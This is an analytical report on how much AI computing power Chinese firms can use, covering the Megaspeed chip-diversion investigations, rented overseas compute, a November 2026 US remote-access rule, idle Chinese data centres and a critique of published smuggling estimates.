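Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it follows American export controls. When Bloomberg published its findings in December 2025, Nvidia said it had found no evidence of diversion, according to MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange that also publishes news. Nvidia added that Megaspeed was owned and run entirely outside China and had no Chinese shareholders. But according to the US government, Nvidia had put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025, a month after the Commerce Department asked Nvidia for records of its sales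 to the company. Nvidia may just have been cautious during an investigation, but the listing makes its public reassurance less convincing.

In November 2026 Megaspeed hired an American law firm to conduct a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). A list of serial numbers and locations could settle much of the question if investigators could compare it with Nvidia's shipping records. But the list would show only where the chips are now, and the law firm works for Megaspeed.

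### Ownership and the investigations

C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that traces illicit networks, reported in September that Megaspeed has a web of ultimate owners who "may have ties" to China. This casts doubt on Nvidia's description of the company but does not refute it, because ties to China do not have to be shareholdings.

Ownership matters because the United States bars companies from selling Blackwell chips to Chinese companies as well as from shipping them to China. A government memo reaffirmed that ban in May 2026, while officials were examining whether sellers had used a loophole to supply Chinese firms' subsidiaries abroad. If Megaspeed were really a Chinese company, some of its purchases might have been unlawful even if every chip had stayed in Malaysia.

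C4ADS also looked for restricted chips that had reached China by other routes. It found 50 shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million, and at least 56 chips that Chinese universities and research institutes bought between July 2025 and January 2026. These totals are minimums because C4ADS counted only chips that documents named explicitly. Still, Megaspeed's imports were worth more than 300 times as much as the 50 shipments, so any estimate of smuggling depends heavily on what happened at that company.

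The United States and Singapore are both investigating Megaspeed, and neither investigation has publicly concluded. The US Commerce Department began investigating in 2024, and the Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation. Singapore's police and customs have been investigating suspected false declarations about servers sent to Malaysia since February 2025, including whether the servers were then sent elsewhere. Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the police found insufficient evidence that Megaspeed's former chief executive, Alice Huang, had committed an offence. They warned her for giving inaccurate information about her role and barred her from returning to Singapore. AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026) reports that Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence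 Wong, said in late November that the investigation into the company was continuing.

On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department moved to add Megaspeed and six other companies to its Entity List. The department cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not say that any took place, as Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out. One of the other six, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is reportedly a subsidiary of Alibaba, which says Apex has never diverted restricted chips.

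McGuire questioned whether the listing would stop sales, because it omits a footnote that usually extends such bans to chips made outside the United States. BIS replied that other rules already cover those chips, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). Either way, US authorities say Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed 17 months before the listing, and the listing does not help locate the missing chips.

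### How Chinese firms use chips abroad

Megaspeed is a neocloud, a company that specialises in renting out AI hardware. It leases Nvidia chips to Alibaba at many of its sites in Southeast Asia. Its Malaysian subsidiary Speedmatrix ran chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, according to a New York Times report cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

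In a typical arrangement, a company based outside China buys the chips, installs them and signs a contract with a Chinese customer. The customer's engineers send their code and training data to the site, run the job from China and copy the finished model back. At one byte per parameter, a model with three trillion parameters takes up three terabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection could transfer in about 40 minutes. No chips cross the Chinese border, so customs records show nothing unusual.

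Large customers can also have a whole cluster built for them. The most important known example is the Johor cluster that the American company Oracle runs for ByteDance. Its size is uncertain, which makes it the biggest source of variation in ChinaTalk's estimate of rented computing power. ByteDance has also worked with Aolani Cloud to use Nvidia chips abroad.

Smaller AI companies also rent chips abroad. Moonshot AI, the Beijing developer of the Kimi models, had a $150 million deal to use Blackwell chips in Indonesia, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. A B300 rented for $7.72 an hour at the end of October, according to one price index. At that price, $150 million would pay for about 19 million hours, or 2,200 chips running for a year. If a B300 counts as 2.5 H100e, like a B200, that is about 17 times the computing time DeepSeek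 reported for V3. Moonshot may have negotiated a lower price, which would buy more computing time.

It is sometimes hard to tell whether a firm has rented chips or bought them. *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell product, and had used others in Thailand, probably to train its models. He called this a breach of export rules. But Hess (2026), in *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*, wrote in early November that American law did not stop cloud companies from selling computing power to Chinese firms. Both could be right if Moonshot owned some of the servers and rented the rest, but Kratsios did not distinguish between the two.

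### How much computing power Chinese firms rent

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese firms can use about 1.03 million H100e in other countries, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. That is more than it estimates for any other source, including chips made in China.

ChinaTalk's estimate comes from a Monte Carlo simulation, which picks a random value for each uncertain quantity from a plausible range, adds up the results and repeats the process many times. ChinaTalk gave a range to each known project by ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and others in Southeast Asia, and further ranges to data centres in the United States, Europe and the rest of Asia. It based these ranges partly on tender documents. A few projects, such as one by the Chinese company INF Tech, have confirmed chip counts. ChinaTalk then applied a multiplier to account for undiscovered projects.

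The multiplier is the weakest part of the estimate, because the evidence for it is by definition missing. If it applies to the whole sum, raising it from 1.2 to 1.8 would increase the estimate by half without any new evidence. The range of 600,000 to 1.8 million therefore reflects the author's judgement more than measurement, and the true figure could easily lie outside it.

Cloud companies hold better data but treat their customer lists as confidential. ChinaTalk heard many stories of Chinese customers pressing neoclouds for chips but could not find out how many neoclouds had agreed. A customer may also rent through a company registered elsewhere, so even the operator may not know who is using the chips. Each extra company in the chain makes the final user harder to identify. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) describes a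 CBS News investigation that found Chinese-owned companies in the United States leasing or selling advanced chips to firms in Southeast Asia.

"Can use" is also a loose measure because it combines long leases with short rentals. A firm that has leased a cluster for three years controls it much as an owner would, while one that rents by the hour may have no chips next month. The combined total is therefore neither a count of the chips under firms' control nor a measure of how much they use over a given period.

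ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese firms can use these chips for large-scale training, because sending data over long distances causes delay. That seems wrong for training at a single site, where the chips that have to exchange results are all in the same building and their distance from the engineers in Beijing hardly matters. Delay would be a serious problem only if a firm tried to train one model on chips in both Johor and China. A commenter on the article suggested that China's own limits on sending user data abroad are a bigger obstacle.

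### The November 2026 rule on remote access

The American rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 applies to the chips' supplier and operator. A company needs a licence to export advanced chips, or to transfer them within a country, if it knows they will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to firms with headquarters in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. A foreign subsidiary of a Chinese parent counts as Chinese.

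"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's rating in these units is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. For an H100:

1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800

The limit is therefore about 757 H100s, or 300 B200s at roughly 40,000 each. DeepSeek's V3 cluster would be 2.7 times the limit. But 757 chips could do the same work in about five months, so a patient company could still train a model like V3 within the limit. Renting at several sites would not get around the limit if the operator had networked them to work as one, because the rule counts such data centres together.

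The rule also covers operators that obtained their chips lawfully and later switch them to Chinese customers. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, data centres that already served Chinese firms above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The rule makes an exception for commercial recommenders, presumably software that chooses videos or products for users. The firm calls the rule's statements about the legality of earlier rentals contestable, so operators may dispute whether those rentals broke any rule.

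A Chinese firm could avoid the rule's separate licence requirement for Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries by moving its business to Europe. It would still face the limit on remote access, which applies worldwide.

Much depends on what operators know about their customers and how hard they check. In January 2024 the Biden administration proposed requiring cloud companies to identify their foreign customers, but no such requirement is in force. A Chinese firm could hide behind a front company, as buyers of smuggled servers allegedly did. Even so, BIS should learn more about Chinese rentals from the licence applications than any outsider now knows. BIS must enforce the rule but says the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, which is unusual.

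### What Moonshot could lose

Moonshot cancelled its $150 million Indonesian deal in the week the government announced the rule. People familiar with the company told Reuters that the time between its major models could grow from six months to a year or longer if it lost all its overseas computing power. If Moonshot's progress depended only on chips, this estimate would mean it gets at least half of its computing power abroad.

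That is probably too simple. Moonshot could rent chips inside China, and its releases also depend on ideas and training data. The sources were anonymous, and Chinese companies have reason to overstate the damage if they hope to get the rule changed before the comment period ends in January.

Z.AI, another Chinese developer, has delayed a model with about three trillion parameters. One source told Reuters that the new rule could push its release into 2027. But the model was already late, partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers). It will be hard to tell how much each cause contributed to the delay.

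Asian data centres are also looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones. The index price for renting a B300 fell by 7% between the end of October and late November, though a single month's change could have other causes.

### Would rented chips count in a crisis?

The United States has no publicly known way to turn off Nvidia chips remotely, so it would have to rely on the companies and governments that control the buildings they are in. Oracle, as an American company, would have to obey an order to stop serving ByteDance. A Malaysian operator could refuse and keep its chips running, but it would risk losing access to future chips, repairs and software. Most operators would probably comply, since they need Nvidia more than they need any one Chinese customer.

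Host governments also have reasons to cooperate. Wong has said he does not want companies to use Singapore to get round American controls, and Malaysia plans to alert its data centres to firms on the American blacklist.

In a long confrontation, then, China could not count on most of the million H100e that ChinaTalk estimates. These chips are also a poor secret reserve, because their operators can see how much power they draw and who pays for them.

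The chips Chinese firms use abroad are more useful before a crisis. DeepSeek's V3 run would have taken about 57 days, well under the 90 days that the new rule gives existing services. A Chinese company with warning of a cut-off could finish a training run and copy the model home, where no American order could reach it. The United States could give less warning next time, since the November rule took effect three days after BIS filed it.

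Chinese firms might also try to physically move the chips to China, as middlemen allegedly did for DeepSeek. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors say $510 million worth of servers reached China in about three weeks. Those servers held perhaps 12,000 to 16,000 chips. At that rate, moving the 86,000 chips at Megaspeed's known sites would take four or five months.

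## China's idle and half-used data centres

Many of the idle AI chips in China are in data centres that local governments, state companies and speculators rushed to build in 2023 and 2024. No American order can shut these chips off, so they could be a more dependable reserve than chips in Malaysia, if Beijing could put them to use.

### The building rush

In 2022 Beijing launched Eastern Data, Western Computing, a plan to build data centres in western provinces, where electricity is cheap, to serve customers in the east. After ChatGPT appeared, many companies and local governments assumed they would profit simply by owning AI chips. They announced more than 500 data-centre projects between late 2023 and early 2024, according to Sixth Tone's *Can China’s Unused Data Centers Get a Second Life?* Reuters (2025) reviewed procurement documents and found that state investment in such centres rose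 tenfold in a year, to 24.7 billion yuan (about $3.4 billion) in 2024.

Demand then fell short. Many Chinese firms were training their own language models in 2023, but most soon gave up. ChinaTalk's *China’s Weird Chip Surplus, Explained* repeats an estimate that firms were still actively training only about 10% of the 188 models approved by October 2024, though it warns that the estimate has no source. By September 2024, renting Nvidia chips was cheaper in China than in the United States, despite the export controls.

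Many of the new centres were also too small or too far from customers. *Tech war* (Che, 2024) reported that officials had tacitly told state-backed projects to favour Chinese chips, which are harder to combine into large clusters. A former manager at the AI company SenseTime told Che that these chips worked with only certain models. Local governments had little reason to worry about these problems. According to *500 AI Computing Centres Nationwide* (Saige Dadao, 2026), a Chinese commentary, their targets were for investment, racks and total computing speed, while operators earn money only from the computing hours they sell.

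### What the utilisation figures measure

People use "utilisation" for several different things:

| Figure | What it measures | Period |
|---|---|---|
| 32% | Chip-hours used, as a share of chip-hours supplied | First half of 2024 |
| 20–30% | Estimates by four industry sources, without a definition | Mid-2025 |
| 36.8% | Chip-hours used, as a share of chip-hours supplied | 2025 |
| Under 30% | Work done, compared with the chips' rated speed | Mid-2026 |
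| Under 20% | Racks filled at one new site in western China | 2026 |

CAICT, a think tank under China's industry ministry, calculated that AI computing centres supplied 3.8 billion chip-hours in 2025 and that customers used 1.4 billion, or 36.8%, according to Huxiu's *Beware the Computing Bubble* (2026). Chinese newspapers often take this to mean that more than 60% of the country's AI computing power is idle.

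That is probably wrong. One chip running all year supplies 8,760 chip-hours, so 3.8 billion chip-hours is a year's supply from only about 434,000 chips. Chinese firms lawfully bought nearly 1.5 million H20s alone. Unless CAICT uses a larger unit, its figure leaves out most of China's chips, probably including the big internet companies' own clusters. The figure is therefore a poor guide to the whole fleet, for which one demand-based estimate assumes 20%.

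The unused 2.4 billion chip-hours are equivalent to about 274,000 chips sitting idle all year. That would be about 41,000 H100e if the chips were all H20s, or about 219,000 H100e if they were all Huawei 910Cs.

Not all unused speed is a reserve that someone could simply switch on. Zhang Jin, a manager at Tencent Cloud, explains the figure of under 30% as the product of two shortfalls. The average chip carries about half the load it could, and it runs at about 60% of the speed it should:

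0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3

More customers would fix the data centres' low load, but fixing their low speed takes engineers who can tune the software, and these are scarce. At one centre, utilisation rose above 80% only after the manufacturer sent its own team, according to Economic Daily's *How to Resolve the Computing “Shortage” and “Idleness”* (2026).

Reports of half-empty data centres can also mislead because empty racks contain no chips, so they add nothing to China's computing power today. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026), a SemiAnalysis article, mapped more than 1,000 Chinese facilities with over 24 gigawatts of capacity and found high vacancy alongside a shortage of AI capacity. If the empty space has power and cooling, it could take uninstalled chips, such as the H200s reportedly in storage in Hong Kong.

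### Whether the surplus lasted into 2026

Demand for running models among Chinese users and companies grew from just over one trillion tokens a day at the start of 2025 to 100 trillion by the end of that year and 140 trillion by March 2026, according to figures from the Fujian provincial government (2026). TechNode's *China’s daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (2026) reported that the number had passed 500 trillion by June.

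This demand has taken up the best capacity. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said that almost no chip in the company's cloud servers was idle. Economic Daily reports that a leading model company stopped taking new subscribers because it was close to its limit. *Making 500 AI Computing Centres Useful and Profitable* (Guo, 2026), a commentary by a Shanghai academic, says that centres with Nvidia or Huawei chips are running almost full, while most of those with lesser-known Chinese brands are idle. Some high-end chips are still worth 70% of their original price after five years.

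Utilisation also varies with size and location. Guo puts it at 60–85% in the best centres with thousands of chips, but at 25–45% in most centres of that size that are state-owned or in western China. The west has 32.6% of China's AI computing power but, by market estimates, 11% of the demand.

So a surplus remained into 2026, mostly in weaker chips and badly run sites. *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short* (Liang, 2026) described the same split in July. The current size of the surplus is unclear. Guo and Economic Daily both quoted the 36.8% figure as current in autumn 2026, but it describes 2025, before daily token use rose fivefold. Some of the idle chips they describe may have been put to use since.

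### The official total

China's data policy agency, the National Data Administration, puts the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops, or 1,590 exaflops, at the end of 2025. An exaflop is a billion billion operations per second. The figure is in the agency's *Digital China Development Report* for 2025, published in full on 8 June 2026. Many accounts leave out the numerical precision, but *Report: China's Intelligent Computing Power Ranks Second in the World* (Gao, 2026), a story from the state news agency Xinhua, gives it as 16-bit.

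An H100 is half as fast in 16-bit arithmetic as in 8-bit, so the total in H100e depends on which kind of operation the agency counted:

- If all 1,590 exaflops are 16-bit: 1,590 × 10¹⁸ ÷ (989.5 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.6 million H100e
- If they are all 8-bit: 1,590 × 10¹⁸ ÷ (1,979 × 10¹²) ≈ 0.8 million H100e

The higher number follows from the agency's own label, but the true figure would be lower if some operators reported the 8-bit speeds that manufacturers often advertise. Differences in numerical precision have caused confusion before. The National Data Administration's *Digital China Development Report (2024)* (2025) gave 280 exaflops for computing of every kind in 2024, measured in 32-bit arithmetic. Gu reported that the research firm IDC and the server maker Inspur put AI computing alone at 725 exaflops for the same year.

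The official series also has an odd jump in it:

| Date | Exaflops | Agency |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 788 | Industry ministry |
| December 2025 | 1,590 | National Data Administration |
| March 2026 | 1,882 | Industry ministry |
| June 2026 | 2,185 | Industry ministry |
| June 2026 | 2,450 | National Data Administration |

In 16-bit terms, the rise in the second half of 2025 equals about 810,000 H100e. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 chips in all of 2025, or roughly 640,000 H100e, and lawful H20 sales had almost stopped. Smuggled chips, other Chinese brands and late installation could explain part of the gap. But the two numbers come from different agencies, so a difference in coverage or precision probably explains some of it. The industry ministry's increase between March and June 2026 is more plausible, at about 306,000 H100e, compared with the 220,000 a quarter that Epoch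 AI expects from Huawei alone.

China may be able to use more computing power than the national total, which presumably leaves out chips that Chinese firms rent abroad. Owners of smuggled chips also have good reason not to declare them. *China Builds More Than 100,000 High-Quality Datasets* (Gao, 2025) reports that the agency's monitoring system covered 857,000 petaflops by the end of 2025, just over half of the national total it counts.

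The total could also be too high. Local officials whose targets include petaflops may exaggerate, and the count may include chips that have failed or that nobody has switched on. Like H100e, the unit does not account for memory, networking or software.

The official total and the 36.8% utilisation rate cannot describe the same chips, so the idle reserve of about a million H100e that they would suggest together is unreliable. Even the mid-2025 total, spread over 434,000 chips, would make the average chip nearly twice as fast as an H100, when most Chinese-owned chips are slower than an H100. The estimate of 41,000 to 219,000 H100e calculated above is better supported, though it leaves out any idle chips that CAICT did not cover.

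### Connecting the centres

To use these chips as one pool, a central operator would have to know which are free, send jobs to them, move the data quickly and pay the owners. The same software would also have to run on different brands of chip. In 2025 an official at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) described a state-run cloud that would pool chips this way, without customers needing to know which ones they were using. China aimed to connect its public computing centres through common standards by 2028.

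Beijing first tried to stop the surplus from growing. Its state planning agency tightened the review of projects planned after 20 March 2025 and barred local governments from taking part in small ones. Reuters counted more than 100 cancelled projects in the 18 months to July 2025, compared with 11 in 2023.

Officials have made much more progress in monitoring chips than in sharing them. At the end of 2025, the National Data Administration's trial system could assign work to 96,000 petaflops of computing capacity, or about 97,000 H100e in 16-bit terms. That was 11% of the capacity it monitored and 6% of the official national total.

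The industry ministry runs a separate China Computing Platform, which covered ten provinces in August 2025 and has since expanded to all 31 on the mainland. The platform has more than 10,000 registered business users and over 2,000 products for sale, according to *New Steps in Coordinating Computing Power Nationwide* (Shao, 2026), which gives no figure for how much work the platform has sent to idle chips. By September 2026 officials were monitoring over 60% of the country's computing power (*With Over 60% of Computing Power Monitored, How to Build an Integrated Network?*, People's Daily Overseas Edition, 2026).

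Guo says the network now links 578 pools of computing power, but that efficiency drops sharply when a job runs across different makes of chip. Economic Daily points out that the centres also belong to many investors, who lack a trusted way to measure and bill for work they do for one another. In an emergency, Beijing could order state-owned centres to cooperate and settle the bills later, but their software would still be incompatible.

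### Serving many users or training one model

Scattered centres are much better suited to serving models than to training a large one, because each site serving a model needs only its own copy. A server with eight 910Cs has 1,024 gigabytes of memory, enough for DeepSeek's V3, which needs about 671 gigabytes at one byte per parameter. A small centre with a few such servers could serve users by itself, and different centres could use different chips as long as each had a working version of the model.

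Chinese commentators often say the western centres are too far away for this. Guo cites delays of up to 100 milliseconds between some regions and Shanghai, while some applications need delays of no more than five. That rules out jobs such as controlling a self-driving car, but someone already waiting several seconds for a chatbot's answer would hardly notice the difference.

Distance matters even less for generating training data, in which a model writes text or solves problems for a later model to learn from. No user is waiting, and the centres can send results back in batches. Small sites can also adapt existing models. According to CAICT's *Research Report on AI Computing Infrastructure* (2025), a few hundred petaflops is enough to serve models and to train those with around ten billion parameters or fewer, while the initial training of a large model calls for a cluster of 10,000 high-end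 chips.

A large training run is harder to divide because its chips constantly exchange updates to the model. For a model the size of V3, one set of updates at two bytes per parameter is about 1.3 terabytes. Sending it over a 10-gigabit-per-second line would take 18 minutes, while a training step usually lasts seconds. A 400-gigabit-per-second line would cut this to 27 seconds, but the links inside a single eight-chip B200 server carry data almost 300 times as fast, based on figures in ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal*. Faster chips would also sit idle at every step until slower ones finished.

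Engineers can reduce the traffic by combining updates less often, and China is building faster links. *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*, a blog post by the data-centre contractor Introl, describes a network that opened in December 2025, connects 40 cities and supposedly achieves 98% of the efficiency of a single data centre. The post is weak evidence that the network could train a leading model, because efficiency depends heavily on the job.

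The National Data Administration counted 42 clusters of at least 10,000 chips at the end of 2025, but some may be unable to train a single model using all their chips together. An Lin, a research director at Alibaba Cloud, has warned that some 10,000-chip clusters are spread over several sites, and that others are in one building but split between separate jobs. If Beijing wanted another large training cluster, moving matching chips to one site might work better than connecting their current sites.

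## How outsiders estimate China's total AI compute

Outside estimates of China's AI compute at the end of 2025 range from about 1 million to 2.8 million H100e, largely because they count different things. The lowest estimate includes only chips that Chinese companies bought lawfully from American firms or from Huawei. The highest adds smuggled chips and chips rented abroad. Smuggled chips are the hardest to count of those inside China.

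### Multiplying dealers by sales

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, CNAS, 2025) estimates that smugglers brought about 140,000 AI chips into China in 2024. It models two smuggling routes. In one, shell companies buy small numbers of chips from resellers in other countries. In the other, smugglers set up a real cloud company, buy large numbers of chips directly from server makers and send some of them on to China. The estimate comes from a Monte Carlo simulation that draws each unknown, such as the number of front companies or the size of an order, from a range.

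Epoch AI later borrowed a simpler version, which multiplies the number of dealers by the chips each one handles. It assumes 38 to 150 dealers in 2024 and 204 to 12,000 chips per dealer a year. If both quantities follow a lognormal distribution (a curve with a long tail of high values), the median of each is the square root of its low end times its high end:

√(38 × 150) ≈ 75 dealers

√(204 × 12,000) ≈ 1,565 chips per dealer

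75 × 1,565 ≈ 118,000 chips

That is close to CNAS's 140,000. The number of dealers varies only fourfold, but the chips per dealer vary almost sixtyfold, so most of the uncertainty comes from how many chips a typical dealer sells. CNAS thought the true total could be anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

Grunewald and Fist also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for banned chips. The sellers who stated their stock claimed an average of about 1,200 chips for servers and 400 for separate cards, which implies around 100,000 H100s in all. A Chinese start-up founder had guessed in 2024 that the country held more than 100,000. These figures are similar to the model's result but add little support for it. Several dealers may advertise the same chips, and a dealer can claim stock he would still have to order.

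If 140,000 chips were smuggled, they would have supplied about 10% of the training compute and 6% of the inference compute that China acquired in 2024. Estimates for the training share ranged from 1% to 40%.

### Dividing known cases by a detection rate

Epoch AI's April 2026 estimate covers 2024 and 2025 and combines two methods. One method starts from 12 known diversion cases involving about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. It reduces that number because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, then divides the result by the share of smuggling that Epoch AI thinks investigators and reporters have detected.

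The simulation repeats this many times with different values. One simplified draw, using middle values, would go like this:

- Supermicro: three-quarters of the $2.5 billion worth of servers reached China, or 106,000 H100e.
- Megaspeed: half of the 50,000 missing chips reached China, or 55,000 H100e.
- Other cases: all of the chips reached China, or about 30,000 H100e.
- Accuracy: 80% of this total of 191,000 is true, which leaves 153,000.
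- Detection: the known cases are 25% of all smuggling, so the total is 153,000 ÷ 0.25, or about 610,000 H100e.

The published median for this method is 530,000, with a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Changing only the detection rate in the draw above produces nearly the same range:

| Detection rate | Total smuggled, H100e |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 million |
| 25% | 610,000 |
| 60% | 255,000 |
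| 80% | 190,000 |

Epoch AI's main text gives a range of 10–80% for this rate, with a median of 25%, while a note gives 10–60%, with a median of 24.5%. The note's figures are consistent, since a lognormal distribution from 10% to 60% has a median of 24.5%. For 10–80%, the median would be 28%. But a 28% rate would turn the 153,000 in the draw into about 540,000, which is closer to the published 530,000 than the 624,000 that 24.5% gives. This is weak evidence for the wider range, because a lower guess for Megaspeed would reverse it. The choice of range mainly affects the low end of the estimate, which is a quarter lower if the rate can reach 80%.

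Epoch AI based its median on detection rates for corporate fraud (33%) as well as tax evasion (25%).

A single detection rate may be wrong for chip smuggling even if it is the right average for fraud. Supermicro and Megaspeed dominate the known cases, and schemes that large are probably easier to find than small ones. If investigators have already found most of the large schemes, dividing all detected smuggling by 25% overestimates the total. In the draw above, that division implies 460,000 H100e of undetected smuggling, more than three times the whole Supermicro purchase.

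Later reports suggest there may be at least one more big scheme. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) cites a report in The Information that Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former chief executive, helped arrange shipments worth at least $7.5 billion, in which Chinese companies allegedly moved about 240,000 banned Nvidia chips into China. The claim comes from two people who know her, and it is unclear how many of these chips Megaspeed had bought.

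If none of the new scheme's chips were already counted, the known cases would grow from 157,000 chips to almost 400,000. Assuming that investigators still detect only 25% of smuggled chips, that would imply a total of 1.6 million. But finding a large scheme should raise the share detected. Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling through 2025 is 466,000 chips, which could include the new scheme but would mean that few other smuggled chips remain undetected.

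Estimates can also fall. Nvidia has said it identified "substantially" all of Megaspeed's chips after visiting more warehouses, but Grunewald says it has not disclosed how many were in those warehouses. Two of the eight data-centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited denied having Megaspeed's servers. If Nvidia is right and no Megaspeed chips went to China, the draw above gives 435,000 H100e instead of 610,000.

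### Why the combined median is higher than expected

Epoch AI's other method estimates sales by dealers in China. It extends the CNAS calculation to 2025, assuming 20 to 200 dealers and a higher limit on sales during the months when the United States banned the H20. It then adds chips that companies import without a dealer. The median estimate is 700,000 H100e, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

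Both methods estimate the same chips, so Epoch AI averages the two estimates and gives more weight to the one from diversion cases. The resulting median is 660,000 H100e, with an interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That median looks too high, because a weighted average of 530,000 and 700,000 that favours the lower number should be below 615,000.

The difference arises because Epoch AI averages the individual draws, and both sets of draws include some very high values. Suppose each method could give 300,000, 600,000 or 1.5 million, all equally likely. The median of each is 600,000. Averaging one draw from each gives nine equally likely results, in thousands:

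300, 450, 450, 600, **900**, 900, 1,050, 1,050, 1,500

The median is now 900,000, because a very high draw raises the average more than a very low one reduces it. The combined interval is narrower than either original interval because extremes are rarer. Each method alone gives 1.5 million one time in three, but the average does so only one time in nine.

The effect is smaller with realistic distributions. Treating the two estimates as independent and lognormal, with 60% of the weight on diversion, gives a median of about 660,000 and an interval of 290,000 to 1.5 million, almost exactly what Epoch AI published.

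The narrower interval is justified only if the two methods' errors are unrelated, which is doubtful. Five cases appear in both sets of evidence, and both methods depend heavily on what reporters happened to find. If Epoch AI had instead picked one method at random for each draw, using the same weights, the median would have been about 590,000 and the interval 190,000 to 1.9 million. This wider interval better reflects how uncertain the estimate is.

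### Comparing the smuggling estimates

ChinaTalk made its own estimate for 2025 and used CNAS's for 2024. Epoch AI set the three side by side, with 90% intervals in brackets:

| Year | Estimate | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | CNAS | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 |
| 2024 | Epoch AI | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 159,000 |
| 2025 | ChinaTalk | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 312,000 |
| 2025 | Epoch AI | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) | 480,000 |

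Epoch AI's chip counts are 24% and 30% higher than the others, but its H100e figures are 54% higher in both years. It assumes that smugglers brought in newer chips, with fewer A100s in 2024 and about as many Blackwells as older chips in 2025. The Supermicro indictment and the Financial Times report on smuggling during the H20 ban support the assumption about Blackwells.

Chip counts are easy to confuse with totals in H100 equivalents (H100e). *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. This is probably Epoch AI's estimate of 466,000 chips. ChinaTalk's smuggling total is a similar number, 452,000, but it is measured in H100e and represents much less hardware.

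These estimates are also not independent. ChinaTalk and Epoch AI both built on CNAS's work, and all three groups relied on many of the same news stories. New information can change the estimates a lot. When prosecutors announced the Supermicro case, ChinaTalk's median estimate for 2025 rose from 240,000 H100e to 312,000.

### Adding up the supply

ChinaTalk is the only one of the three to estimate everything that Chinese firms can use. Its supply-side count, from April 2026, adds four sources:

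| Source | H100e | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful purchases from foreign firms | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chinese-designed chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Chips used remotely in other countries | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

Huawei supplied more than three-quarters of the Chinese-designed computing power, with about 600,000 910Bs and 650,000 910Cs. Nine smaller designers, led by Alibaba's T-Head, together sold almost as many chips, but those chips average 0.17 H100e each. ChinaTalk considers this part of the count more reliable than its figures for smuggled or rented chips because it comes largely from company reports.

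ChinaTalk's smuggling figure is slightly too high on its own assumptions. ChinaTalk counts each of CNAS's 140,000 chips as one H100e, as if they were all H100s or H200s, but about a third of the chips in CNAS's model were A100s. Using the 103,000 H100e from Epoch AI's comparison instead would reduce ChinaTalk's smuggling total to about 415,000 H100e.

ChinaTalk added the low ends of its four estimates to get a low end of 1.8 million for the total, and added the four high ends to get the high end. The true total would be at either end only if all four estimates were too high or all four were too low. If their errors were unrelated, a 90% interval would be roughly 2.2 million to 4 million. Some errors may cancel out, because if more of Megaspeed's chips went to China, fewer were available to rent in Malaysia. But the ranges for smuggling and remote access are partly guesses, so the wider range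 for the total may still be safer.

Remote access could change the total most. A May 2026 post, *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimates that Chinese companies could be using between 670,000 and nine million H100e from cloud providers. The high figure is an upper limit on what might be available after American AI companies have taken their share, not a likely value. But even the lower half of the range extends well beyond ChinaTalk's limit of 1.8 million.

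### Working backwards from demand

The next day, ChinaTalk published a second estimate by a different writer, based on the work Chinese chips do. The two writers compared results only after they had finished, and both arrived at about 2.8 million H100e.

The demand-side calculation has four steps:

- Serving models and other inference work keeps 237,000 H100e busy around the clock.
- Inference chips are busy 55% of the time, so the work needs 237,000 ÷ 0.55, or about 431,000 H100e.
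- Training takes 298 million H100e-hours a year. Training clusters run for four months a year at 80% utilisation, which gives 2,336 hours per chip and a need for about 128,000 H100e.
- The two add up to about 558,000 H100e. ChinaTalk assumes that 20% of all China's chips are working at any moment, and 558,000 ÷ 0.2 is about 2.8 million.

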